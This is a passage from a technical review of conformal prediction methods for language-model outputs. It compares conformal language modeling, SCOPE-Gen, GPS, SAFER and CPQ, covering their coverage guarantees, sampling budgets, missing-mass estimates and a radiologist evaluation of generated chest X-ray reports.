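With α = 0.3 and β₂ = 0.03, β₁ is 0.278. The formula printed in the appendix instead has 1 − α − β₂ in the numerator, which would make β₁ equal to 0.691 and guarantee average coverage of only 30%. That formula is correct if α stands for the coverage target instead of the miss rate, so it is probably a slip in notation. The experiments can't have used it as printed, because raising α would then have made the target stricter and the sets larger, but raising α from 0.3 to 0.4 reduced the X-ray sets of conformal language modeling from 14.4 reports to 8.1.

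For each experiment, the researchers tried ten values of β₂ and kept the one that suited conformal language modeling best. This favored the method because, as they acknowledge, a real user would need separate data to choose β₂. But the conversion puts conformal language modeling at a disadvantage, because it counts coverage as zero for every unlucky calibration set.

The hypothesis test adds a further margin. If 300 of the 600 prompts are used for the test, with β₁ = 0.278 and β₂ = 0.03, a configuration passes only if it has at most 68 misses, or 22.7%. Conformal language modeling would then typically cover about 77% or more of new prompts, although the user asked for an average of 70%. Some of its extra answers are needed only for this additional coverage. The disadvantage shrinks with more data, and Quach and colleagues had thousands of calibration prompts. Kladny and colleagues deliberately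 chose small calibration sets because their method is meant for cases where labels are expensive.

Unlike conformal language modeling, SCOPE-Gen guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets, so coverage with a particular set can be below target. Kladny and colleagues recommend holding back some prompts to estimate the coverage a calibration achieved. They did this with 300 test prompts for each of 36 combinations of task, α and calibration size, and eight of the estimates were below target. The largest shortfall was for news summaries with 300 calibration prompts, where the estimate was 55% and the target was 60%. Estimates from 300 test prompts have a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so some of these shortfalls may be due to chance, but others may be real.

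Failed calibrations weaken the average guarantee further. In theory, a failed calibration returns every possible answer, so it counts toward the average as 100% coverage. If 20.3% of calibrations fail, as for X-ray reports, the rest need average coverage of only 62% to bring the overall average to 70%. A user whose calibration has succeeded therefore can't rely on 70% coverage.

### The test with radiologists

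Kladny and colleagues (2024) left experiments with human judges to future work. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, reports such an experiment. Radiologists compared 970 generated reports, ten for each of 97 X-ray studies, with the images. Their criteria, called CLARITY, require a report to be correct only on clinically important findings. By this standard, 39.4% of the generated reports were admissible. Only 67 of the 97 original reports were admissible, although the automatic checks treat all the originals as the truth.

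The CheXbert F1 score was a poor substitute for the radiologists' verdicts. Averaged by study, its correlation with them was −0.13 (95% interval −0.34 to 0.09). GREEN, which counts clinically significant errors, was the best of the 14 automatic measures, with a correlation of 0.70. The X-ray results from 2024 are still evidence about how many verdicts each method needs under that rule, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how often a set would contain a report that its radiologists accept.

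Kontogeorgis and colleagues then calibrated both methods on the radiologists' verdicts, using 100 random splits into 77 calibration and 20 test studies. Coverage and set size in the table are averages over the successful calibrations only.

| Target coverage | Method | Successful calibrations | Observed coverage | Mean set size (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | SCOPE-Gen, count | 100 | 60% | 3.1 |
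| | SCOPE-Gen, max | 100 | 56% | 3.1 |
| | CLM, count | 48 | 72% | 7.8 |
| | CLM, max | 55 | 70% | 7.8 |
| 70% | SCOPE-Gen, count | 100 | 73% | 8.6 |
| | SCOPE-Gen, max | 31 | 62% | 5.5 |
| | CLM, count | 6 | 64% | 8.9 |
| | CLM, max | 3 | 65% | 8.0 |

At the 55% target, SCOPE-Gen was clearly more useful. It always produced a result and returned about three reports, while conformal language modeling failed about half the time and otherwise returned nearly eight. The coverage of conformal language modeling was also well above the target, as expected from the margins in its test.

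At the 70% target, neither method did well. SCOPE-Gen with the count score reached the target by returning almost all the reports. With the max score, its sets were smaller but covered only 62% of studies after a successful calibration. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the 69 of 100 calibrations that failed count as full coverage. Conformal language modeling calibrated successfully so rarely that its averages mean little.

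Kontogeorgis and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, calibrating with CheXbert on 196 other studies and using the radiologists' verdicts to judge the resulting sets. With a lenient F1 threshold of 0.4 and a 70% coverage target, SCOPE-Gen covered 67% or 68% of the 97 studies with about five reports each. This shortfall could be due to chance. Conformal language modeling covered 75% or 76%, but it returned more than 9.5 of the ten reports on average. With an F1 threshold of 0.6, about the level used in 2024, neither method could be calibrated for 70% coverage.

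## GPS and SAFER: calibrating how many answers to draw

On two of the four tasks in the SCOPE-Gen experiments, a calibrated stopping rule alone returned fewer answers than the same rule followed by two filters. How many answers to draw may therefore matter more than which ones to discard. Two methods from 2025 calibrate the number of draws directly. GPS (generative prediction sets) chooses a number for each prompt before drawing any answers. SAFER finds one number large enough for the prompts as a whole, then filters the answers.

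### Predicting the number of draws

*Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) defines K as the number of draws a prompt needs to get its first admissible answer. A set of k draws contains an admissible answer exactly when K ≤ k, so covering the answer is the same task as finding an upper bound on K. Conformal prediction already has good tools for bounding a single number.

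GPS calibrates the bound as follows:

1. For each calibration prompt, draw answers until one is admissible and record K. If none of the k_max draws is admissible, record k_max + 1.
2. Predict from the prompt how many draws would be enough with probability 1 − α. Call this q(x).
3. Use the calibration prompts to find a correction c that makes up for errors in the predictions.
4. For a new prompt, draw q(x) + c answers, or decline to answer if this exceeds k_max.

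Step 2 uses the formula from the toy case of conformal language modeling, but GPS estimates the chance that a draw is admissible separately for each prompt. The prediction is

q(x) = log α / log(1 − p̂(x)),

rounded up, where p̂(x) is the estimate.

The standard form of the correction in step 3 gives each calibration prompt the score K − q(x), the number of draws by which the prediction fell short. The correction c is the usual conformal quantile of these scores, such as the 90th smallest of 99 when α = 0.1. It is positive if the estimates were too optimistic and can be negative if they were too cautious. The table shows four example prompts with c = 2 and k_max = 20.

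| Estimated chance per draw | Predicted draws | After correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 4 | Draw 4 answers |
| 0.4 | 5 | 7 | Draw 7 answers |
| 0.2 | 11 | 13 | Draw 13 answers |
| 0.1 | 22 | 24 | Decline |

This kind of correction adds the same number of draws to every prompt. In this example, it doubles the number of draws for the easiest prompt and increases it by less than 20% for the third.

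If the prompts are exchangeable, the usual ranking argument gives K ≤ q(x) + c with probability at least 1 − α. This is an average guarantee, and it holds however bad the estimates are, as long as the estimator is fitted on prompts outside the calibration set. If the estimator gave every prompt the same p̂, every prompt would get the same number of draws.

### Prompts that no draw solves

Recording k_max + 1 for an unsolved prompt keeps its score finite, and how much the prompt raises the correction c depends on how many draws GPS predicted for it. Suppose k_max is 20 and the model fails on 15 of the 99 calibration prompts, so K is 21 for each. If GPS had predicted 22 draws for all 15, their scores would be −1 and would not raise c. But if it had predicted two draws for ten of them, those ten would each score 19. Only nine scores may lie above c, so c would be at least 19, and GPS would decline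 every new prompt for which it predicts two or more draws.

A good estimator therefore lets GPS meet targets that conformal language modeling can't. In this example, no selection among 20 draws covers more than about 85% of prompts, so conformal language modeling can't reach the 90% coverage required at α = 0.1. GPS can meet that target by abstaining on prompts for which the draws seem very unlikely to include an acceptable answer.

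The GPS guarantee counts a declined prompt as a success. When q(x) + c is above k_max, the bound K ≤ q(x) + c holds automatically, since K is never recorded as more than k_max + 1. All misses therefore fall on prompts that GPS answers. If it declines 20% of prompts and misses on 10% of all prompts, it misses on 12.5% of those it answers, so a user should ask for both miss rates.

### GPS against conformal language modeling

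Shahrokhi and colleagues tested GPS mainly on writing code and on mathematical word problems, using several language models. For code, a program is admissible if it passes all the tests for its task, so a computer can provide the many verdicts that calibration requires. (A user who had such tests for a new task would have no need of GPS and could draw programs until one passed.)

GPS did better overall than earlier methods, including conformal language modeling. However, Shahrokhi and colleagues found that conformal language modeling did better than GPS on TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B and α = 0.25.

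The two methods use different information, which probably explains both results. Conformal language modeling can stop after one very confident answer, while GPS fixes the number of answers in advance, without using any information from them. This hurts GPS on trivia questions, where likelihood is a fairly good guide to correctness, but it loses little by ignoring likelihood for long texts such as programs. GPS also doesn't need to tune three thresholds, use ordering prompts or leave a margin for a hypothesis test, but it gives up the two-level guarantee.

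Fixing the number of answers in advance also lets a server generate them all at the same time, whereas checking each answer before drawing the next requires generating them one at a time.

### One number of draws for every prompt

*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) looks for the smallest number of draws s that keeps the overall miss rate below α, without trying to predict which prompts are hard. To be sure of this, it computes an upper bound on the true miss rate for each s, using the exact binomial bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

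Suppose that m of N calibration prompts have no admissible answer among their first s draws. The bound is the largest miss rate R that is still compatible with such a low count:

R⁺(s) = the largest R for which P(Binomial(N, R) ≤ m) ≥ δ.

If the true rate were any higher, the probability of a count of m or fewer would be below δ. SAFER chooses the smallest s for which R⁺(s) ≤ α.

These are invented counts for 1,000 calibration prompts, with δ = 0.05 and k_max = 20:

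| Draws per prompt | Prompts with no admissible answer | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 26.3% |
| 3 | 110 | 12.8% |
| 7 | 46 | 5.8% |
| 8 | 41 | 5.3% |
| 9 | 37 | 4.8% |
| 20 | 31 | 4.2% |

For α = 0.05, SAFER draws nine answers per prompt. With seven, only 4.6% of the calibration prompts get no correct answer, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.8%. At α = 0.04, even 20 draws are not enough, so SAFER abstains from the whole task, whereas GPS abstains on individual prompts. SAFER cannot identify prompts that the model is unable to answer, so at α = 0.05 it returns nine wrong answers to each of them.

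As in conformal language modeling, SAFER leaves a wider margin below α when there are fewer calibration prompts. At α = 0.05, it allows 38 misses among 1,000 prompts (3.8%) but only four among 200 (2%).

The paper's proof bounds the miss rate for one fixed s, but SAFER chooses s after looking at all the counts. This would normally require a correction for multiple tests, but SAFER doesn't need one because extra draws never remove an admissible answer, so neither the true miss rate nor the bound can rise as s grows. The choice therefore amounts to fixed sequence testing from k_max down.

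The bound is at most α exactly when the binomial test in conformal language modeling gives a p-value of at most δ. This stage of SAFER is therefore the same as the FIRST-K baseline of Quach and colleagues, which also draws a fixed number of answers and rejects none. Wang and colleagues write that earlier methods either assumed that sampling always finds a correct answer eventually or overlooked unreachable targets. This criticism is unfair to conformal language modeling, which certifies no configuration when the target is unreachable.

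SAFER builds on TRON, which *Sample then Identify* (2024) introduced. TRON also calibrates a single number of draws for all questions and then selects among the answers, and it works with any model that can be sampled repeatedly. But its calibration does not account for the possibility that no draw succeeds. Wang and colleagues measured a miss rate above 6% for TRON with OpenChat-3.5 on trivia questions at α = 0.03. One would expect about that rate if the model could not solve 3% of the questions at all and TRON controlled the miss rate only on the rest. SAFER's miss rate stayed below the target for all five models in that comparison.

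### Removing unreliable answers

In its second stage, SAFER discards answers with high estimated uncertainty. Like SCOPE-Gen, it calibrates the filter only on prompts for which sampling produced an admissible answer. It then uses conformal risk control, with a second tolerance β, to choose the strictest threshold at which the filter rarely removes every admissible answer.

In the example, 963 of the 1,000 prompts have an admissible answer within nine draws. With β = 0.1, the rule is

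(prompts that lose every admissible answer + 1) / 964 ≤ 0.1,

so the threshold may cost at most 95 prompts their last admissible answer.

The uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer, though Wang and colleagues call it entropy. It is computed by summing −log p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. The score isn't adjusted for length, so the filter tends to discard longer answers. This matters little for trivia but would matter a lot for reports. For models that don't expose their probabilities, such as GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues instead use the frequency of an answer among the samples.

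The two tolerances combine in the same way as the steps of SCOPE-Gen. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, consider 10,000 new prompts at the limit of both. Sampling fails on 500 of them, and the filter spoils 950 of the other 9,500, which makes 1,450 misses. In general, the combined miss rate is at most

1 − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − αβ,

or 14.5% here.

Wang and colleagues state this as a two-level guarantee, meaning that it holds for at least 95% of calibration sets, but their proof doesn't support that. The bound on the number of draws is two-level, but conformal risk control keeps the filter's miss rate below β only on average over calibration sets. An unlucky set can give a filter that is too strict, and the outer probability of 1 − δ doesn't account for this. SAFER also uses the same prompts for both stages, and the SCOPE-Gen analysis showed that this breaks the exchangeability the filter needs.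 With 1,000 prompts, the effect of this reuse is probably small.

Both problems are simple to fix. Calibrating the filter on separate prompts would restore exchangeability, and choosing its threshold with a binomial test would make its guarantee two-level. Each fix would make the sets somewhat larger.

### SAFER on trivia and conversations

Wang and colleagues tested SAFER on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from ScienceQA, and 2,000 from CoQA, in which a model answers a series of questions about a passage. They used half of the questions for calibration and half for testing. An answer was admissible if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6. The table gives the mean miss rates after filtering with β = 0.1.

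| Model | TriviaQA, α = 0.05 (limit 14.5%) | CoQA, α = 0.25 (limit 32.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2% | 27.4% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.5% | 30.8% |

All the means are below the limit, including those for the other values of β, from 0.05 to 0.4. But the result for Llama on trivia questions has a spread of 1.6 percentage points, presumably the standard deviation over random splits. If so, one standard deviation above the mean is 14.8%, which exceeds the limit, and more than 5% of the splits probably exceeded it too. Some of that variation comes from the finite test set, but one would expect this pattern from a filter whose guarantee holds only on average.

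On CoQA, some models' miss rates fall further below the limit because the number of draws must be a whole number. With β = 0.05, Llama missed on 23.5% of the CoQA questions in total, which suggests a miss rate of about 19% from sampling alone. With one draw fewer, the miss rate would presumably have exceeded 25%.

For Llama on trivia questions, filtering with β = 0.1 reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5. But the filtered set may miss on up to 14.5% of prompts, compared with at most 5% for the unfiltered one. A user who accepts 14.5% could also skip the filter and draw fewer answers. In the invented example, the upper bound on the miss rate for three draws is 12.8%, so three unfiltered answers would meet the looser target. The reduction from 7.9 to 5.5 doesn't show whether the filter beats this simpler option on real questions. SAFER also doesn't remove duplicates, so several of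 the 5.5 answers may be the same.

The researchers repeated the tests with three other admission rules: word overlap, a program that checks whether two answers imply each other, and a small language model acting as judge. The miss rates again stayed below the limits, but some of the printed results are hard to believe. Under the second rule, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-3B missed on only 5.1% of trivia questions after filtering. Filtering can only remove answers, so sampling alone missed on at most 5.1%, even though SAFER picks the smallest number of draws that keeps the miss rate under 50%. If SAFER drew only one answer per question, this three-billion-parameter model would have had to answer about 95% of the questions correctly from memory. The researchers may have used a stricter α than the one printed. One ScienceQA caption also gives α as 0.05, while the limits printed below it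 correspond to 0.5.

The default similarity rule may also be too lenient. All five models, including the smallest, met a 5% target on trivia questions without any reference text. A similarity threshold of 0.6 could accept a wrong name that resembles the right one.

When the researchers reduced the calibration share from half of the trivia questions to a tenth, or 200 questions, the miss rates stayed below the limits. They present this as evidence that the method uses data efficiently. The guarantee holds with little data, but the wider margin requires more draws or more abstentions.

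### A number per prompt or one for all

In the example used earlier for conformal language modeling, half of the prompts are easy, with a 55% chance of an admissible answer on each draw, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The target miss rate is 10%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that these chances are known exactly and that calibration needs no margin.

| Rule | Draws, easy prompts | Draws, hard prompts | Mean draws | Misses, easy prompts | Misses, hard prompts |
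|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number for all | 32 | 32 | 32 | almost 0% | 19% |
| One number per prompt | 3 | 45 | 24 | 9% | 10% |

Choosing the number of answers to draw separately for each prompt takes a quarter fewer draws than using one number for all prompts, and it spreads the misses evenly. When every prompt gets 32 answers, most of those drawn for an easy question are unnecessary, while the miss rate on hard questions is twice what the user asked for.

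The result changes if k_max is 40. SAFER's 32 draws are still within the limit, and they cover 81% of the hard prompts. GPS would need 45 draws for each hard prompt, so it would decline all of them. If a declined prompt is as bad as a miss, as it might be for a translator who needs a draft to work from, SAFER is the better choice. In medicine, declining may well be better than giving a long list that has about a one in five chance of containing nothing correct.

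GPS is designed to give every prompt about the same chance of an acceptable answer, not to minimize the total number of draws. Drawing five answers for easy prompts and 34 for hard ones would reach the same 10% miss rate overall with fewer draws, 19.5 on average. The misses would then fall mostly on hard prompts again, because each of the last draws for them lowers the miss rate only slightly.

Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction*, do minimize a total, but for numerical outputs, such as a taxi's destination, rather than text. Their method draws again for an input if the expected gain in coverage justifies the extra draw and the increase in set size. At the same average number of draws, it made prediction sets about 12% smaller on synthetic data and 37% smaller on taxi routes in Porto. On the taxi routes, it drew more samples near junctions and fewer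 on straight roads. For text, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* found that adapting the number of queries to the prompt helped most when the average budget was tight, and helped little once uniform sampling already found most of the correct answers.

GPS saves draws only if its estimator can tell easy prompts from hard ones. Otherwise, it needs as many draws as using a common number for every prompt, plus the work of training the estimator. That training requires extra prompts with verdicts before calibration can begin. SAFER needs only samples and verdicts for its first stage, and likelihoods or answer frequencies for its filter. Someone with a few hundred labeled prompts and no idea what makes them difficult would probably do better with the common number. With thousands of prompts and an automatic check, as in programming, the estimator is likely to be worth training.

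### When a model may stop reasoning

A similar test can decide when a model has reasoned long enough before giving a single answer. *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained small classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal state, whether stopping now would give the same answer as reasoning to the end. Learn then test sets how high this estimate must be before the model may stop. On 50 held-out problems similar to those used for calibration, this cut reasoning tokens by up to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, but on three other benchmarks it cut them by at most 20%. The guarantee is only for agreement with the model's final answer, which may be wrong. A classifier trained to predict correctness was overconfident, partly because the model never solves some problems. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) therefore adds a rule for giving up on problems that the model probably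 can't solve within its budget.

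## Estimating the answers not yet seen: conformal prediction with a query policy

GPS predicts how many answers a prompt needs before it draws any, and SAFER draws the same number for every prompt. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, by Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, presents CPQ (Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle), which decides during sampling, based on how often the answers repeat. If eight draws all give the same answer, the ninth will probably repeat it, but if all eight differ, the model probably has more answers. CPQ estimates the total probability of the answers not yet seen, and uses such estimates to decide when to stop drawing and when to warn the user that the right answer may be missing from the set.

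### Missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 20%, and C, D, E and F 5% each. Ten draws produce A six times, B twice, and C and D once each. The missing mass is the total probability of the answers not yet drawn. Here those answers are E and F, so the missing mass is 10%.

A user doesn't know these probabilities and has only the ten draws. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is

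N₁ / t,

where t is the number of draws and N₁ is the number of answers that appeared exactly once. In the example, C and D appeared once, so the estimate is 2/10 = 0.2. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his code-breaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

To see why it works, we can compare each of the ten draws with the other nine. A draw's answer is missing from the other nine exactly when it appears only once in all ten. This is true of two draws, so a draw's answer is new compared with nine others 20% of the time.

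The same argument in symbols starts from an answer with probability p, which appears exactly once in t draws with probability t · p(1 − p)^(t−1). Adding this up over all answers and dividing by t gives

E[N₁ / t] = Σ p(1 − p)^(t−1).

The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after t − 1 draws, because an answer with probability p adds p to the missing mass if all t − 1 draws miss it. *Forking* (2026) uses the same identity to estimate how often a familiar passage will continue in a new way. For the model above, after ten draws, the estimate averages 0.153 and the true missing mass averages 0.141.

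A single estimate can be much further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on the error that holds with a chosen probability for any distribution of answers. At 95% probability and ten draws, the bound is 1.7, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. It falls to 0.1 only after about 2,600 draws. Typical errors are much smaller than the bound. In Noorani and colleagues' simulations with 100 possible answers, the estimate followed the true missing mass closely, though they acknowledge that it can be noisy with very few draws.

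The count also depends on which answers are treated as the same. If "Paris" and "It's Paris" remain separate, both may count as answers that appeared once, and *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes the estimate too high. CPQ therefore groups answers by meaning, using Llama 3 8B to judge whether one answer implies another. Two answers match if one implies the other and there is no contradiction in the reverse direction. This rule can merge answers with different meanings. "March 1998" and "June 1998" both imply "1998", so if "1998" comes first, all three end up in one group. In a check on trivia questions, however, three other ways of grouping answers gave almost the same results.

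### When to draw again

CPQ limits the average number of draws per prompt to a budget B, whereas k_max limits the draws for each prompt separately. The query policy divides this budget among prompts to minimize the average missing mass.

Each further draw on a prompt reduces the expected missing mass by less than the one before. If another draw would reduce it by 0.03 on one prompt, while the last draw on a second prompt reduced it by only 0.01, moving a draw from the second prompt to the first lowers the average missing mass. Such moves stop helping once the next draw would give about the same reduction on every prompt, so the best policy is to keep drawing on each prompt until the expected reduction falls below a common threshold.

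The size of this reduction can also be estimated from the counts. The missing mass shrinks by p if the next draw gives a new answer with probability p. On average, the reduction is therefore the probability that the next draw is new and the one after it repeats the same answer. Pairs of this kind are answers that have appeared exactly twice. With N₂ such answers, Noorani and colleagues derive the estimate

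expected reduction ≈ 2N₂ / t².

In the example, only B appeared twice, so an eleventh draw should reduce the missing mass by about 2/100. In the simulations, this estimate of the reduction fluctuated much less than the difference between successive Good–Turing estimates.

The stopping rule in the printed algorithm reverses the inequality that the underlying theorem requires. The algorithm treats the reduction as a negative change and stops when that change is at or below a negative threshold, which is when another draw would help most.

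Even the corrected rule can stop too early, because the estimated reduction is zero until some answer has appeared exactly twice. It would stop after one draw on every prompt unless the user set a minimum number of draws. The estimate is also zero after five draws that all give different answers. Stopping there is sensible if the model's probability is spread over thousands of answers, since each further draw would add very little. But with only ten equally likely answers, five draws all differ 30% of the time, and a sixth would then reduce the missing mass by 0.05 on average.

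Tuning CPQ's query policy requires no reference answers or verdicts, which is one practical advantage over GPS. CPQ tries different thresholds on a separate group of prompts and picks one that keeps the average number of draws within B.

### A label for everything else

When none of the sampled answers is right, CPQ can still add the label "Everything Else" (EE) to the set, which stands for all the answers that the model did not give. A user who sees this label knows that the right answer may not be among those listed.

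Let T(X) be the number of draws for prompt X, C(X) its prediction set and Y the right answer. The full problem is to choose a query policy and a rule for building sets that

minimize E[ λ · 1{EE ∈ C(X)} + number of sampled answers in C(X) ]

subject to P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α and E[T(X)] ≤ B.

The indicator 1{…} is 1 if the set includes EE and 0 otherwise. The penalty is 1 for each listed answer and λ for including EE, and Noorani and colleagues assume λ is very large. They solve for the query policy and the set rule separately, which they acknowledge only approximates the best joint solution.

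For the set rule, think of coverage as something to buy as cheaply as possible. Listing an answer with probability p buys p of coverage at a cost of 1, and adding EE buys the missing mass at a cost of λ. The best plan takes the entries with the most coverage per unit of cost until it reaches 1 − α. Since λ is very large, it lists every sampled answer to every prompt before it uses EE even once. The following scores produce this order:

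- a sampled answer scores 1 minus its estimated probability;
- EE scores 2 minus the estimated missing mass.

A set contains every entry that scores at most q*, a threshold that calibration chooses.

The paper also gives a Good–Turing formula for the probability of a sampled answer, (r + 1)N_{r+1} / (tN_r), where r is the number of times it appeared and N_r the number of answers that appeared r times. This formula fails on the ten-draw example. No answer appeared seven times, so A gets a probability of zero, while C and D get 0.1 each. *Besting Good–Turing* notes that the method is most useful for rare items and that practitioners use plain frequencies for common ones. Noorani and colleagues do something similar in their experiments, where they rescale the frequencies to leave room for the missing mass. Multiplying each frequency by 0.8 gives these scores:

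| Entry | Times drawn | Estimated probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| B | 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| C | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| D | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Everything Else | 0 | 0.20 | 1.80 |

With q* = 0.9, the set contains A and B. With q* = 1.5, it contains all four answers, and with q* = 1.85, it also contains EE. At q* = 1.85, the set includes EE for every prompt with an estimated missing mass of 0.15 or more.

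Calibration is ordinary split conformal prediction. Each calibration prompt contributes the score of its correct answer if the model gave it, and the score of EE if the model didn't. The threshold q* is the usual quantile of these scores.

### What the guarantee covers

If the calibration prompts and the new prompt are exchangeable, then

P(the set lists the right answer or includes EE) ≥ 1 − α.

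This is an average guarantee. It holds no matter how inaccurate the estimates are, as long as the prompts used to tune the query policy are separate from those used to choose q*.

This guarantee is weaker than one that the set lists an admissible answer. Returning EE for every prompt would give 100% coverage, just as GPS could meet its target by declining every prompt. Because CPQ can return EE, it has no coverage ceiling and can meet any α with any budget, while conformal language modeling may certify nothing. If a fraction e of sets include EE, the guarantee implies only that at least 1 − α − e of prompts get a list with an admissible answer. With 90% coverage and EE in half the sets, this lower bound is 40%.

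### Tests on shapes, arithmetic and dates

Noorani and colleagues tested CPQ on three tasks with short answers that a program could check by exact match. Llama 3 8B had to name shapes from their drawing instructions and answer questions about dates (250 prompts each), and Mixtral-8x7B had to solve arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K dataset (300 prompts). The researchers removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, used half the prompts for calibration, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

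The first experiments compared CPQ with two simpler versions, at average budgets of 30 draws for shapes, 20 for dates and seven for arithmetic. One version drew a fixed number of answers and used a simpler calibration rule. The other added the query policy but kept the simpler calibration rule. The query policy and the new set rule each reduced the share of sets containing EE.

They then compared CPQ with conformal language modeling (CLM) and SCOPE-Gen. Neither method uses EE, so the researchers added it to both. They set CPQ's budget to match the average number of draws the other methods used. The last column is coverage minus the share of sets with EE, which gives the share of prompts whose set lists the right answer and has no EE.

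| Task and target | Method | Coverage, counting EE | Sets with EE | Right answer listed, no EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 60% | CLM | 58% | 40% | 18% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 68% | 38% | 30% |
| | CPQ | 61% | 7% | 54% |
| Arithmetic, 95% | CLM | 93% | 70% | 23% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 93% | 61% | 32% |
| | CPQ | 95% | 16% | 79% |
| Dates, 70% | CLM | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 78% | 51% | 27% |
| | CPQ | 71% | 25% | 46% |

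CPQ did best on every task, but the comparison is probably unfair to conformal language modeling. The paper describes the change to that method only as an extension of its output space and gives no rule for when to add EE. The modified version missed its coverage target in 13 of 15 comparisons, by up to eight percentage points, although the original's hypothesis test normally keeps coverage above the target. On arithmetic with an 80% target, the modified version used EE on 48% of prompts, while CPQ nearly met the target without EE, reaching 79% coverage with no more draws on average. The comparison also omits set sizes, so CPQ may have avoided EE partly by returning longer lists.

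The paper does give set sizes for a separate test of GPT-4o's answers to SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions chosen to make GPT models fail. At a 60% target, CPQ reduced the share of sets with EE from 16% for the simplest version to 4%, but it listed 3.5 answers per prompt instead of 0.85, a trade that a large λ favors.

At an 80% target, CPQ listed only 1.7 answers on average and used EE on 40% of prompts. Under the printed rule, a higher target can only add entries to a set built from the same draws, so the average should not have fallen. According to the first version of the paper, from June 2025, CPQ removes other answers when it has to include EE, which would explain the drop. The experiments therefore seem to have used a different rule from the theorem's. Under that rule, the coverage proof applies only if EE means that any answer could be right, including those the model gave.

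A higher coverage target can make the results less useful if sets with EE omit the sampled answers. On SimpleQA, the share of prompts whose sets had a right answer and no EE fell from 57% at the 60% target to 39% at the 80% target. On dates, it fell from 55% at the 60% target to 18% at the 90% target, where 72% of sets included EE. The budgets on dates also changed with the target. Someone who wants the most usable answers should compare these shares at several targets on separate data before choosing a target.

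### Ten copies of a wrong answer

Noorani and colleagues derive both rules for an ideal model, one that generates each answer with exactly the probability that the answer is right. The missing mass is the probability that the next answer will be new. For the ideal model, this equals the probability that no answer drawn so far is right, but for a real model the two can differ.

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, no answer has appeared exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero, just as it would be after ten copies of the right answer. The estimate gives no reason to continue querying, even though more queries might produce the right answer. A model that gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time will be wrong on all ten draws with probability 35%. The estimate can also be high when the right answer is already in the sample. For example,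 it is 0.5 after five copies of the right answer and five different wrong ones.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that more than 68% of confident errors by instruction-tuned models persisted when the researchers sampled ten more times. Agreement between samples was barely better than guessing at separating confident errors from confident correct answers.

Reasoning before answering can make a model's errors more repetitive. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on one mathematics set, the probability of a match rose from 30% to 49%. The models were also wrong less often with reasoning,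 so a reasoning model may still get better prediction sets overall. But when it fails, its estimated missing mass is more likely to be small.

Calibration corrects the overall coverage rate. A calibration prompt with ten copies of a wrong answer gets the highest possible score, 2 − 0 = 2, so these failures can raise q*. With 99 calibration prompts and α = 0.1, q* is the 90th smallest score. If nine prompts score 2, they all rank above 90th place and need not affect q*, so similar new prompts get a wrong answer without a warning. If ten prompts score 2, q* is 2 and every set includes EE. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* reports this outcome in 24 of the 29 combinations of model and dataset it tested.

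The coverage guarantee holds in both cases, but calibration can't direct the warning to the prompts that need it. CPQ bases its sets entirely on how often each answer appeared, so ten copies of a right answer and ten copies of a wrong one lead it to include EE in both sets or in neither. More calibration data would make q* more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two. Distinguishing them would take information beyond the counts, such as a second model's judgment of the answer or a search for evidence.

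## When no sampled answer is correct: the ceiling on coverage

CPQ can warn a user that the right answer may be missing, but it can't supply that answer. No method that picks its sets from a model's samples can cover more prompts than the number that have at least one admissible sample. This ceiling explains many of the failed calibrations in earlier sections.

The proof takes one step. Let M be 1 if at least one sample for a prompt is admissible, and 0 otherwise. The prediction set C contains only samples, so any admissible answer in C is also among the samples, and

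P(C contains an admissible answer) ≤ P(M = 1).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the scores, the thresholds or the amount of calibration data. *MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the miss rate between failed sampling and failed selection, as SAFER does.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the ceiling is 92%, meaning that at least one sampled answer is correct for 92% of prompts. Out of 100 prompts, the target allows ten misses, and eight occur because no sample is correct. Selection can therefore discard all the correct answers for only two of the other 92 prompts, or 2.2%. To stay within that limit, the filter has to keep nearly every sample, so sets grow as the target coverage approaches the ceiling.

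### ConU assumes that the samples contain an answer

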